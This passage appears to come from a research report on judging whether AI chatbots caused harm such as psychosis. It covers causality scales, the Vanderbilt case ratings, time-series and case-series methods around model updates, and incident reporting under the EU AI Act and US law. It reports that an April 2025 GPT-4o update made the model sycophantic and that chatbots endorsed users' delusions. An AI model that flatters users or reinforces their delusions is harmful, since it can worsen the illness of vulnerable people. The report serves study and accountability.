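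The cases were easier than most because Ha and colleagues chose reports with complete start and end dates for every drug. Even so, the models did poorly in the middle of the range. The *F*<sub>1</sub> score combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure that runs from 0 to 1. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.898 for "unlikely" but only 0.293 for "possible", the grade that many chatbot cases would receive.

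Lopez and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents, which searched the literature, checked drug labels, classified the evidence and reasoned about each case. A junior human assessor then read the output and assigned the Naranjo points. The final grades matched the expert reference for 79.4% of 1,562 drug-event pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. A single report supplied 371 of those pairs, and the junior assessor also seems to have helped set the reference scores, which would make agreement more likely. The question about alternative causes was again the hardest, with a kappa of 0.269.

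None of these studies included harm from a chatbot, and newer models may do better. For now, a model could help by finding passages in a long record that bear on each question, while a person checks the dates and assigns the points. Investigators should also avoid using a company's model to grade harm attributed to that company's chatbot.

### The Vanderbilt ratings

The closest thing to a causality scale for AI harm is the set of four roles (catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object) that Bergson and colleagues applied to patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They started with 578,058 records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. They searched notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters read the notes, discarded irrelevant matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into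 three groups. The raters agreed in 86.1% of cases, and a third person settled the rest.

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis: chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (60.7%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (17.6%) |
| AI in the delusions, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (28.5%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of everyone who had received mental health care. That figure could easily be too low, because the search would miss any patient whose clinician never asked about chatbots or never wrote down the answer.

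Two raters then assigned a role to the AI in each of the 28 cases, again with a third person to break ties. They chose amplifier for 18 (64.3%), object for 6, catalyst for 3 and coauthor for none, and one case fitted no role. The raters agreed 83.3% of the time. If both used the roles in roughly the final proportions, they would have agreed about 47% of the time by chance, which implies a kappa of about 0.68. This is better than most of the results for drug scales, but it comes from a small number of cases at one hospital.

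The roles cannot replace a causality scale because they describe what the AI did, not how strong the evidence for it is. A patient entered the AI psychosis group only if the raters had already judged that chatbot use worsened the illness. "Amplifier" could therefore cover both a well-documented deterioration and one that a clinician mentioned only in passing, and the raters had no separate grades for "possible" and "probable". The ratings also did not require evidence about alternative causes or about what happened when patients stopped or restarted chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated the rating system and call for prospective studies that include patients' chat logs.

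The high share of first episodes has more than one explanation. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), co-investigator Julia Sheffield says that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that could worsen their psychosis. That search for answers would also lead people to use chatbots more *because* they were falling ill. Clinicians may also ask more about recent changes in a patient's life when the patient has a first episode, and so record more chatbot use.

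### Combining likelihood ratios

An assessor can estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and multiply the ratios instead of adding fixed points, so the weight of each piece depends on the case. A recurrence always adds 2 Naranjo points if the assessor accepts it, but its likelihood ratio can be large if nothing else changed and close to 1 if the person had also stopped an antipsychotic.

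The table gives illustrative low, middle and high estimates of how strongly each observation suggests that ChatGPT contributed to Ms. A's first episode. The starting odds are 1 to 4, as in the earlier examples.

| Observation | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions soon after first use | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Recovery after stopping | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Recurrence after resuming | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2 |
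| Combined ratio | 0.8 | 2.75 | 12 |
| **Probability that ChatGPT contributed** | **17%** | **41%** | **75%** |

The low estimate for the recurrence is below 1 because the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. An assessor might expect this more often if the chatbot had never been a cause.

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) recommends this kind of check for drug cases, to see whether a conclusion holds across plausible assumptions or depends heavily on uncertain ones. The conclusion here depends heavily on uncertain assumptions, since varying only the ratio for timing, with the others at their middle values, moves the probability from 26% to 58%. The other two ratios make less difference, so better evidence about her state of mind before she opened ChatGPT would help more than further debate about her recovery.

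This method can also consider an abrupt onset, which both drug scales leave out. It handles missing evidence better too, because a dechallenge that nobody could observe has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. On the Naranjo scale, such a case can't earn the points for dechallenge but must still meet the same thresholds. This method can therefore still assign a high probability of causation to a death if the other evidence is strong.

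The likelihood ratios are guesses, and "41%" sounds far more exact than "possible". The Naranjo weights are guesses too. Gallagher and colleagues point out that neither the original paper nor any later one justified the weights or the boundaries between the bands. With likelihood ratios, a critic can at least see which guess to dispute. An assessor who uses ratios should publish the range along with the middle value, and one who uses a scale should publish the answer to each question along with the total.

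Ms. A's ratios are not independent, either, because lost sleep may explain both her sudden onset and her recurrence. An assessor who has already allowed for lost sleep in one ratio has to take that into account when estimating the other. A Bayesian network, which maps how each factor affects the probability of the others, can represent such links directly. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* describes experience with an expert-defined network of this kind for drug reports. Experts could draw a similar network for chatbot use, sleep, medication and psychosis, but most of its probabilities would have to come from studies that nobody has done yet.

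## Looking for jumps across many people when a model changes

A company that updates a chatbot can change the exposure of millions of people on the same day. Anna's illness may have led her to spend six hours a day with a chatbot, but it cannot have affected when the company released a new model. So if cases of psychosis jump just after a release, reverse causation is a much weaker explanation than it would be for Anna alone. Withdrawing a model provides a similar test in the other direction, like suspending David's account but across a whole population.

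However, the date of a change can depend on the level of harm. In October 2025 Character.AI, which runs a popular companion chatbot, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), this followed intense legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide. If a company acts when harm is unusually high, harm will probably fall afterwards even if the change does nothing. An update can also change who uses a product. If a friendlier model attracts people who are already unwell, the number of ill users will rise even if the model makes nobody worse.

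### The interrupted time series

An interrupted time series projects the old trend forward from a dated event and compares it with what happened. The formula is the one used for David's weekly scores, with a population in place of one person:

*Y*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*t* + β<sub>2</sub>*D*<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(*t* − *T*)*D*<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
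|---|---|---|
| *Y*<sub>t</sub> | Outcome in week *t* | First psychoses among a chatbot's users that week |
| β<sub>0</sub> | Starting level | 40 |
| β<sub>1</sub> | Old slope | Rises by 0.5 a week |
| *T* | Week of the event | An update in week 20 |
| *D*<sub>t</sub> | 0 before the event, 1 from then on | – |
| β<sub>2</sub> | Change in level | Jumps by 6 at once |
| β<sub>3</sub> | Change in slope | Rises by a further 1 a week |
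| ε<sub>t</sub> | Scatter around the trend | – |

The old trend predicts 52 cases in week 24 (40 + 24 × 0.5). The change in level adds 6 and four weeks of the steeper slope add 4, for a total of 62.

A change in level suggests that the update harms people quickly, and a change in slope suggests that harm builds up with use. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) advise researchers to decide which change to expect before they look at the outcome. Researchers who choose after seeing the data are more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

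Bad weeks also tend to follow bad weeks, which is called autocorrelation. The model in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* allows for this by splitting the scatter into two parts:

ε<sub>t</sub> = ρε<sub>t−1</sub> + *w*<sub>t</sub>.

The first part carries over a share ρ of last week's deviation, and *w*<sub>t</sub> is new random noise. Sixty weekly counts contain about as much information about the average level as 20 independent counts if ρ is 0.5. An analyst who ignores this will report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

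Lopez Bernal and colleagues demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They estimate from 59 months of hospital admissions that the ban reduced acute coronary events by 11% (relative risk 0.894, 95% confidence interval 0.864 to 0.925). They consider lung cancer a less suitable outcome because it follows smoking after a long and variable delay, whereas smoke affects the heart quickly. For the same reason, the method should work better for suicidal crises, which can develop within hours, than for psychoses that take a year to develop.

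Another event around the same time can produce a false jump. In Italy, hospitals had been gradually adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000. Researchers can guard against false jumps with a *control series*, which tracks the same outcome in a group that outside events would affect but the change would not. For a chatbot update, the control series could come from users of a rival chatbot. A staggered release is better still. If a company sends an update to Canada in March and to France in May, and harm jumps in each country after its update, few outside events could explain both jumps.

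### Thirty disruptions to companion chatbots

Do and colleagues made the broadest use of this method so far, though they studied what happens when people lose or partly lose an AI companion. They searched for news about 79 widely downloaded apps, and separately for services that had shut down. They found 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

| What the company did | Events | Example |
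|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate shut down |
| Limited the amount or history of conversation | 7 | Chai hid chats more than 14 days old |
| Restricted what users could talk about | 5 | Character.AI limited romantic talk for teenagers |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| Removed one means of access | 2 | SpicyChat left the iPhone app store |
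| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |

Two researchers independently rated every event as high or low on four risk factors, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.83. *Relational discontinuity* is high if the change removes or substantially restricts something that sustained the relationship (22 events). *Population vulnerability* is high if the change directly affects a group such as children (9 events). *Communication deficit* is high if the company gave no adequate warning (20 events). *Transition-support deficit* is high if the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations (22 events).

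Only 19 events had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. Do and colleagues collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums devoted to the platforms, posted between 90 days before each event and 14 days after it. They used existing classifiers, about 90% accurate in earlier tests, to identify posts that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness. They used a word list to measure how positive and emotionally intense any language about grief was.

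For event *i* on day *t*, the expected outcome is

η<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>p(i)</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>*t* + **λ**<sub>i</sub>·**x**<sub>it</sub> + θ<sub>i</sub>*D*<sub>it</sub> + ψ<sub>i</sub>*tD*<sub>it</sub>.

The two α terms are the platform's usual level and the event's departure from it. The slope before the disruption is β<sub>i</sub>, the change in level is θ<sub>i</sub>, and the change in slope is ψ<sub>i</sub>. The control series **x**<sub>it</sub> come from Reddit forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If the mental health forum also became more anxious that week, the estimated effect of the disruption is smaller.

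The model is *hierarchical*, which means that it estimates all the events together. It treats each θ<sub>i</sub> as a draw from a normal distribution with mean

θ<sub>0</sub> + **γ**·**s**<sub>i</sub>,

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the jump for an event with an average risk profile, **s**<sub>i</sub> holds the event's four risk ratings, and **γ** measures how much each rating adds. An event with few posts therefore borrows information from the others, and its estimate moves towards the average for events like it.

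The table converts the results for an average event from log-odds to percentages. The last column gives the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that a post expresses anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Odds that it expresses stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Odds that it expresses suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
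| Stress, further change per day | −0.4% | −1.0% to +0.2% |

The emotional intensity of grief language also rose, by 0.065 on its own scale (−0.038 to 0.164), or 0.23 standard deviations. Some of these intervals include zero because Do and colleagues selected results by a different rule, which allows about 5% of the reported effects to have the wrong sign. No average jump in depression or loneliness met that rule.

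These changes are small. If 1% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to 1.11%. At the estimated rate, stress would take about 15 days to return to its old trend, slightly longer than the study's 14-day follow-up.

Some kinds of disruption had much larger effects than others. The next table compares the immediate jump after events rated high on a risk factor with the jump after those rated low.

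| Risk factor | Outcome | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Suicidal thoughts | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |
| Relational discontinuity | Loneliness | +35.2% | +2.7% to +77.4% |
| Relational discontinuity | Stress | +12.3% | −1.3% to +28.0% |
| Relational discontinuity | Depression | +9.7% | −0.6% to +20.5% |
| No transition support | Loneliness | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108.0% |
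| No transition support | Depression | +7.7% | −3.2% to +19.2% |

Relational discontinuity was also associated with more intense grief language (0.60 standard deviations), but the language was more positive (0.57), perhaps because people were writing fondly about what they had lost. The language was more negative where companies offered no transition support (0.66). The intervals for all three estimates include zero.

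Most of the larger jumps faded. After events with high relational discontinuity, the odds of anxiety fell by an extra 2.5% a day, and those of depression and stress by 1.4% and 0.9%. After events without transition support, loneliness fell by an extra 3.8% a day and depression by 1.2%, although grief language steadily intensified. Poor communication had no clear immediate effect, but depression then rose by an extra 1.4% a day. Population vulnerability made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that it has no effect, because few of the events involved a vulnerable group.

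### Why forum posts may mislead

Distressed language on a forum can jump without a jump in diagnosed harm. Suppose that 1% of posts express suicidal thoughts and that a classifier correctly labels 90% of the posts that do and 90% of the posts that don't. Out of 1,000 posts, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 99, so only about 8% of the flagged posts would express suicidal thoughts. When users write that a company has "killed" their companion, the number of wrong flags could rise without anyone being at greater risk.

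A jump may also appear because different people are posting. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. The forum averaged 125 posts a day, but about 700 a day in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o. If angry or grieving users post more that week and contented ones don't, the average mood of the posts will worsen even if no user's mood has changed.

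The choice of events is another problem, because Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access to the companion altogether or there was documented evidence that they reacted badly. Updates that nobody minded are therefore missing, so the average jump across all updates must be smaller than the average in this collection. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may over-represent controversial events.

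This bias is less of a problem for the comparison between high and low relational discontinuity. All 11 withdrawals were rated high, and they did not need a documented bad reaction to qualify. The eight events rated low left the companion available, so they needed one. The selection probably inflated the jumps in the low group more than in the high group, which would make the true difference larger than the estimate.

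Even a perfect estimate would show only how much losing a companion harms people, not whether using one does. In the Stanford-led experiment, people who agreed to give up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but most of them used it mainly for practical tasks, and they knew they would get it back.

### GPT-4o and the Vanderbilt cases

Many people suspect GPT-4o in particular, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. An update in April 2025 made the model excessively sycophantic (agreeable and flattering), and OpenAI reversed the update within days. Psychiatric News reports that 24 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis at Vanderbilt presented after the May 2024 release, and that the researchers linked this to the model's sycophancy.

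The rate of cases almost certainly rose after the release, but by less than it appears from the 24 out of 28 cases that came after it, because the search of health records covered more time after the release than before. The search ran from 1 December 2022 to 15 April 2026, and 702 of its 1,231 days (57%) came after the release. At a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would fall in that period, and the chance of 24 or more would be only about 1 in 800.

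The number of users also rose. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) puts weekly users at 100 million in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. Morrin and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million from February 2026. We can estimate total use by assuming zero users in December 2022, 100 million in November 2023, linear growth between successive figures, and no change after the last one. On these assumptions, about 89% of all use in the window came after GPT-4o's release.

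| | Share after 13 May 2024 | Cases out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at a constant rate | 57% | 16 |
| Expected if cases rise with weekly users | 89% | 25 |
| Observed | 86% | 24 |

User growth alone therefore predicts slightly more cases after the release than Vanderbilt found. The early user figures hardly affect this result. If ChatGPT had started with 100 million weekly users, the expected number of cases after the release would be 24.

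The 24 cases give no reason to believe that the risk per user rose, but this check does not show that GPT-4o was harmless. With only 28 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the later risk per user runs from about a quarter of the earlier risk to nearly triple it.

The weighting is also rough because it uses worldwide figures for one company's product. Users in Tennessee may have taken up ChatGPT faster or slower than users worldwide. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that the search term "ChatGPT" identified only 53.6% of the patients with AI psychosis, and some of the others may have used another chatbot.

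Some of the later patients may also have been using a model other than GPT-4o. On the same user figures, nearly half of the use after May 2024 came after GPT-5's release in August 2025. A better test would record which model each patient was using when symptoms began and compare the number of cases per user for each model. The hospital would need patients' chat logs to identify the model, and the companies would have to supply the numbers of users.

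### The cluster of onsets in 2025

The other evidence concerns the April 2025 update. Most of the 86 dated onsets in the Human Line Project's accounts fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention the update as a possible reason but add that the cluster may merely reflect growing use.

Growth in use alone does not explain well why the reports are concentrated in those six months. By the user figures above, the period accounts for about 30% of ChatGPT use up to February 2026, when the collection ended, but more than half of the onsets.

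The update alone is unlikely to explain the cluster, because it lasted only days and the cluster lasted months. It could have started delusions that took months to become obvious, but then the onsets should be concentrated in late April and May. Morrin and colleagues also note that OpenAI introduced memory across conversations in the same month as the update. That change stayed in place, so it fits a long cluster better, but the effects of the two changes can't be distinguished using dates that give only the month.

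The cluster could come from how the accounts were gathered, even if risk did not change. The Human Line Project opened its form on 7 August 2025. People are more likely to report something that happened to their family last month than something that happened two years ago, so onsets from the months just before the form opened would dominate. Onsets from late 2025 would be scarce because some families had not yet recognised the problem or found the form when collection ended.

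Dai and colleagues looked at the earlier date, GPT-4o's release, and found a change in how people *used* ChatGPT. They modelled the share of posts on each topic as

λ(*t*) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> γ<sub>j</sub> max(0, *t* − τ<sub>j</sub>),

where τ<sub>j</sub> is the date of the *j*th major release and γ<sub>j</sub> is the change in slope at that date. They refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a bend only if it appeared in at least half of them. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and posts about emotional attachment to it, both began to rise faster at GPT-4o's release.

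The statistical model allows bends only at 12 release dates, so if emotional use had started to grow in April 2024 for some other reason, the model would probably have placed the bend at the nearest release. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and they note that memory was also rolled out in April 2024 and that posts reflect what people find worth posting about. Even if GPT-4o did increase emotional use, that would be a change in exposure, and researchers would still have to show that it led to illness.

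### How press coverage changes the count

Press coverage can create a jump in reports even when the number of illnesses stays the same. Suppose chatbots contribute to 100 cases of psychosis every month and 5% of the families report them. If news stories raise that share to 20%, reports will rise from 5 a month to 20.

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that in 2025 several media outlets described people whose psychotic symptoms had emerged or worsened while they used ChatGPT. Such coverage can affect hospital records, because a psychiatrist who has read one of these stories is more likely to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. The Vanderbilt researchers began their search after clinicians there noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, so the study was more likely to happen at a hospital where cases had recently risen.

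One remedy is to count all first psychoses, whether or not anyone mentions AI. News stories have little effect on how many people need treatment for psychosis. But the effect of an update would be hard to see among so many other cases. At the pooled rate of 26.6 first psychoses per 100,000 person-years, a region with a million adults would have about 22 a month, and chance would typically move that number up or down by 5. A 5% increase would be about one extra case, too few to detect. A country with 200 million adults would have about 4,400 cases a month, and chance would typically move that number by 67. A 5% increase would add about 220 cases, which should be visible if the dates are accurate and most of the extra cases begin soon after the update.

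### Start dates and star ratings

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used the date each person started using a companion chatbot, rather than the date a model changed. It compared the year before that date with the year after, and found more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts afterward. The researchers found 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and took their first post in a Replika forum as the start. They matched them with people who used general chatbots, people who used voice assistants, and people who had posted about neither.

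Three comparison groups help separate the effect of using a companion from the effect of using any new technology. But users chose when to start, and their private troubles may have influenced that choice, whereas those troubles don't affect when a company releases a model. A user's first forum post may also come months after their first conversation with the companion, so the "before" year may already include some companion use.

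Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, used app versions to date changes in Character.AI. They linked 210,840 Google Play reviews to the version current at the time, and called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. The average change between versions was also about 0.3 stars, so a shock can be a change of ordinary size. Many shocks could also be due to chance if versions had few reviews. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and each version has 25 reviews, chance alone will typically move the average by about 0.4 stars.

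Negative reviews of shock versions contained only slightly more angry or sad words than other negative reviews. Most complaints were about faults, filters, advertisements and declining quality, and fewer mentioned addiction or mental health. Ratings are also a poor measure of harm from sycophancy, because users may enjoy a flattering model and rate it highly even while it makes some of them ill.

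### Comparing each person with themselves

The *self-controlled case series* is a method from drug safety that uses only people who had both the exposure and the harm. It compares how often the harm began while each person was exposed with how often it began while they were not. *Death following partner bereavement* describes this as asking "when?" rather than "who?". Because the method compares each person with themselves, genes and upbringing cannot explain a difference, as with dechallenge.

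Suppose researchers follow 60 people for a year, and all of them had a first psychosis and began intense chatbot use that year. The researchers count each person's first 30 days of intense use as exposed. Twelve psychoses began in those 30 days and 48 in the other 335.

- Exposed: 12 / (60 × 30) = 0.0067 per person-day
- Unexposed: 48 / (60 × 335) = 0.0024 per person-day

The ratio is 2.8, so onset was nearly three times as frequent in the first month of intense use. If use had made no difference, about five of the 60 would have fallen ill that month.

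The method assumes that the harm does not affect later exposure, but with chatbots it often will. Suppose that 15 of the 48 unexposed onsets came in the 30 days before intense use began. The onset rate would then be 4.6 times the rate in the remaining 305 days during that month, and 3.7 times during the month after intense use began. People would already have been at higher risk before the intense use, which would suggest that early illness led them to use the chatbot intensely.

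Man, Coghill and colleagues (2016), in *Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations in children*, found this pattern with the stimulant Ms. A was taking. Among 20,586 young people in Hong Kong with a prescription, 103 had a first psychotic event, 25 of them during treatment. The rate during treatment was almost the same as at other times (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.97), but in the 90 days before treatment it was 4.64 times as high (2.17 to 9.92). Man and colleagues think the symptoms that brought children to a psychiatrist may have led to both the psychosis diagnosis and the prescription. A doctor who saw only the prescription and a psychosis recorded soon afterwards could easily have blamed the drug.

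Checking the period before exposure does not always solve the problem. Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues (2022), in *A modified self‐controlled case series method for event‐dependent exposures*, studied COVID-19 vaccination and strokes caused by bleeding in France. People who had had a stroke postponed or cancelled their vaccination, so few strokes appeared just before a dose, and the time after it looked more dangerous by comparison. The standard method showed a significantly higher risk after vaccination when it included no separate pre-vaccination period, but a significantly lower risk when the researchers set aside all the time before vaccination. Hospitals that take away patients' phones could distort a chatbot study in the same way, because patients cannot begin intense use during their stay.

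Death violates another assumption, that the harm does not shorten the time researchers can observe a person. A study of suicide among chatbot users includes only people who lived long enough to start using one, so every death comes after first use, and the months before first use look safe whatever effect the chatbot has. In the French study, 32% of the patients died during the 96 days of observation, half of them within four days of the stroke.

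Ghebremichael‐Weldeselassie and colleagues solve both problems by ignoring any exposure after the harm and counting each person's time up to the planned end of the study, even if the person died earlier. Their method also works when the harm is death, but each period of exposure must have a known, limited length. The two weeks after a vaccine dose meet this condition, but intense chatbot use may not, because it can go on indefinitely.

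Release dates could help here as well. The researchers in the bereavement study could use the standard method because they could see when a partner died even if the patient had died first. The date of a model update is also known for every user, including those who died before it, and doesn't depend on any user's illness. Researchers could count the 14 days after each update as exposed. But if everyone receives the update on the same day, their exposed days are also the same, and a news story or a holiday that week could explain any increase. Researchers would therefore need a staggered release or a comparison group using another chatbot.

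### Why a jump does not identify who was harmed

Suppose a chatbot's users normally have 100 first psychoses a month, they have 130 in the month after an update, and researchers have ruled out every other explanation. The update then accounts for 30 extra cases, or 23% of the 130. The count doesn't show which 30 cases the update caused, so 23% is the starting probability that it caused any given one.

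Even that figure holds only if the update harmed some people and helped nobody. If the update caused 50 cases of psychosis and prevented 20 others, the count would still rise by 30, but the update would have caused 38% of the 130 cases. If it instead made people fall ill a week earlier than they otherwise would have, but within the same month, the monthly count would not change.

Evidence about one person can make their probability much higher or lower than the average. Someone whose log shows that they never used the new model cannot be one of the 30. Someone who had been well for years, and whose delusion first appeared in the new model's replies, is more likely than average to be one of them. A study that took onset dates from chat logs would count Clara among the 130, even though her sister remembers her having the delusion on Easter Sunday, before the update.

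## Wording the finding for regulators, courts and incident databases

Suppose an assessor dates Clara's exposure to the chatbot and the onset of her delusion, weighs the other evidence, and estimates about a 35% chance that the chatbot contributed. That is too low to make the company pay damages, but more than enough to list the case in a public database of AI incidents. The thresholds differ because a mistake has different consequences in each setting.

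Let *c* be the cost of acting when the chatbot did no harm, and *b* the cost of failing to act when it did. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of harm is above

*c* / (*b* + *c*).

If missing a real harm is nine times as bad as issuing a needless warning, a 10% probability justifies the warning. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard of proof in a US civil trial.

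| Purpose | Threshold | Cost of acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Logging an incident | An allegation that an AI system was involved | A misleading entry, which an editor can correct |
| Alerting an EU regulator | A causal link or its "reasonable likelihood"; for a death, suspicion | An unnecessary investigation |
| Changing a product | No single legal threshold | Users lose something useful, or a companion they depend on |
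| Assigning liability | More likely than not, along with other legal requirements | A company pays for harm it did not cause |

A company can decide whether to change a product without determining whether the product caused the harm in any individual case. It could have good reason to withdraw a model that endorses delusions in simulated conversations, even if every reported case is rated only "possible".

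### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has long defined an incident loosely, as an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated. Clara's case would meet this definition once her sister reported it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a stricter definition, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes. Under this definition, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, such as injury to a person's health. If the harm is only potential, the event is an "AI hazard". Clara's case fits neither category well, because her illness was real but the AI system's part in it is uncertain. A database that uses the OECD's definition could list such cases as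 alleged incidents and give each a causality grade.

The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" in its definition of a *serious incident*, but the Act requires "an incident or malfunctioning" of the system, whereas the OECD's definition also covers ordinary use. The difference matters for chatbots, which may harm someone while working as designed. The Commission's draft reduces the difference by treating a system as malfunctioning if it does not perform as its technical documentation states. A chatbot that encourages a delusion would therefore be malfunctioning if its documentation says it challenges delusions.

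### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

*Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. The final deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

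| Serious incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It will often need to, because improvement after a person stops using the system can take weeks to measure. David's improvement after losing his account, for example, took three weeks to measure. A report filed within 15 days will have to rely mainly on the dates, the chat log and whatever the provider knows about other causes.

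Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the Commission's draft, such alterations include changes to log files that make it harder to reconstruct the order of events.

The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty has little practical effect. The amended Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts most systems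 already on the market by those dates unless their design later changes significantly. A company that develops both a high-risk system and the model it is based on will generally report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

A general chatbot like Clara's is probably not high-risk, since people use it for conversation and bookkeeping. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, is more likely to cover it. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should make it easier for a company to report a case that is only "possible".

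### The Commission's guidance on indirect causes

The Commission's draft uses a counterfactual test for Article 73. An incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. That wording seems to cover a chatbot that only hastened an illness, because the person would not otherwise have had that episode at that time.

The draft adds, in an awkwardly worded parenthesis, that it is enough if the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". Clara's 35% falls short if this means more likely than not, but her case might qualify if "reasonably likely" can mean less than 50%. The final guidance could settle the point, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that the Commission had not yet published it.

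The draft also counts indirect causes. In one example, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses them a loan. All four of its examples involve a decision by another person or organisation, and none concerns a user whose own beliefs changed during months of conversation. The draft does, however, count a psychological disease as serious harm if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

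The draft limits causation to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Talking to a chatbot all night is surely foreseeable by now, since companies can see it in their own usage records.

### How US courts treat timing

To prove that a substance caused one person's illness in a US toxic-exposure case, an expert often lists the possible causes and then eliminates as many as the evidence allows. A substance belongs on the list only if there is good reason to think it can cause that illness. An expert who says a chatbot caused someone's psychosis may therefore fail at this step, before the court considers the timing.

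Federal appeals courts have repeatedly refused to accept closeness in time as proof of causation. In *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), a jury found in favour of four people who had suffered strokes or a heart attack after taking a herbal weight-loss product. The appeals court overturned the verdict because the expert evidence was unreliable, and warned that falling ill after taking a drug does not show that the drug caused the illness. In *Moore v. Ashland Chemical* (1998), a man who had smoked for years and had recently had pneumonia developed breathing problems soon after inhaling solvent fumes. The court upheld the exclusion of his doctor's opinion on the cause, giving the timing little weight without an established scientific link.

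Timing counted for more in *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999). A factory worker's sinus disease improved when he stayed away from the talc at work and worsened when he went back, which a drug assessor would call dechallenge and rechallenge. The appeals court let the jury hear his doctor's opinion even though no epidemiological study supported it. The court also had some evidence of general causation, because nobody disputed that heavy exposure to talc irritates the sinuses.

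All three rulings concern what expert evidence a federal jury may hear, and they don't bind California's state courts, where many of the chatbot suits are. Whether judges will treat a chatbot like a chemical is also unclear. A company can argue that only population studies can show whether its product causes psychosis, and a family can reply that the chatbot gave a vulnerable person dangerous advice, whose effect jurors can judge without an epidemiologist. The family's argument is stronger for a specific act that followed specific advice than for an illness that developed over months.

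California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces the test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). In that case, the state's supreme court rejected the older jury instruction on "proximate cause", partly because it could lead jurors to look for whatever was nearest to the harm in time or space.

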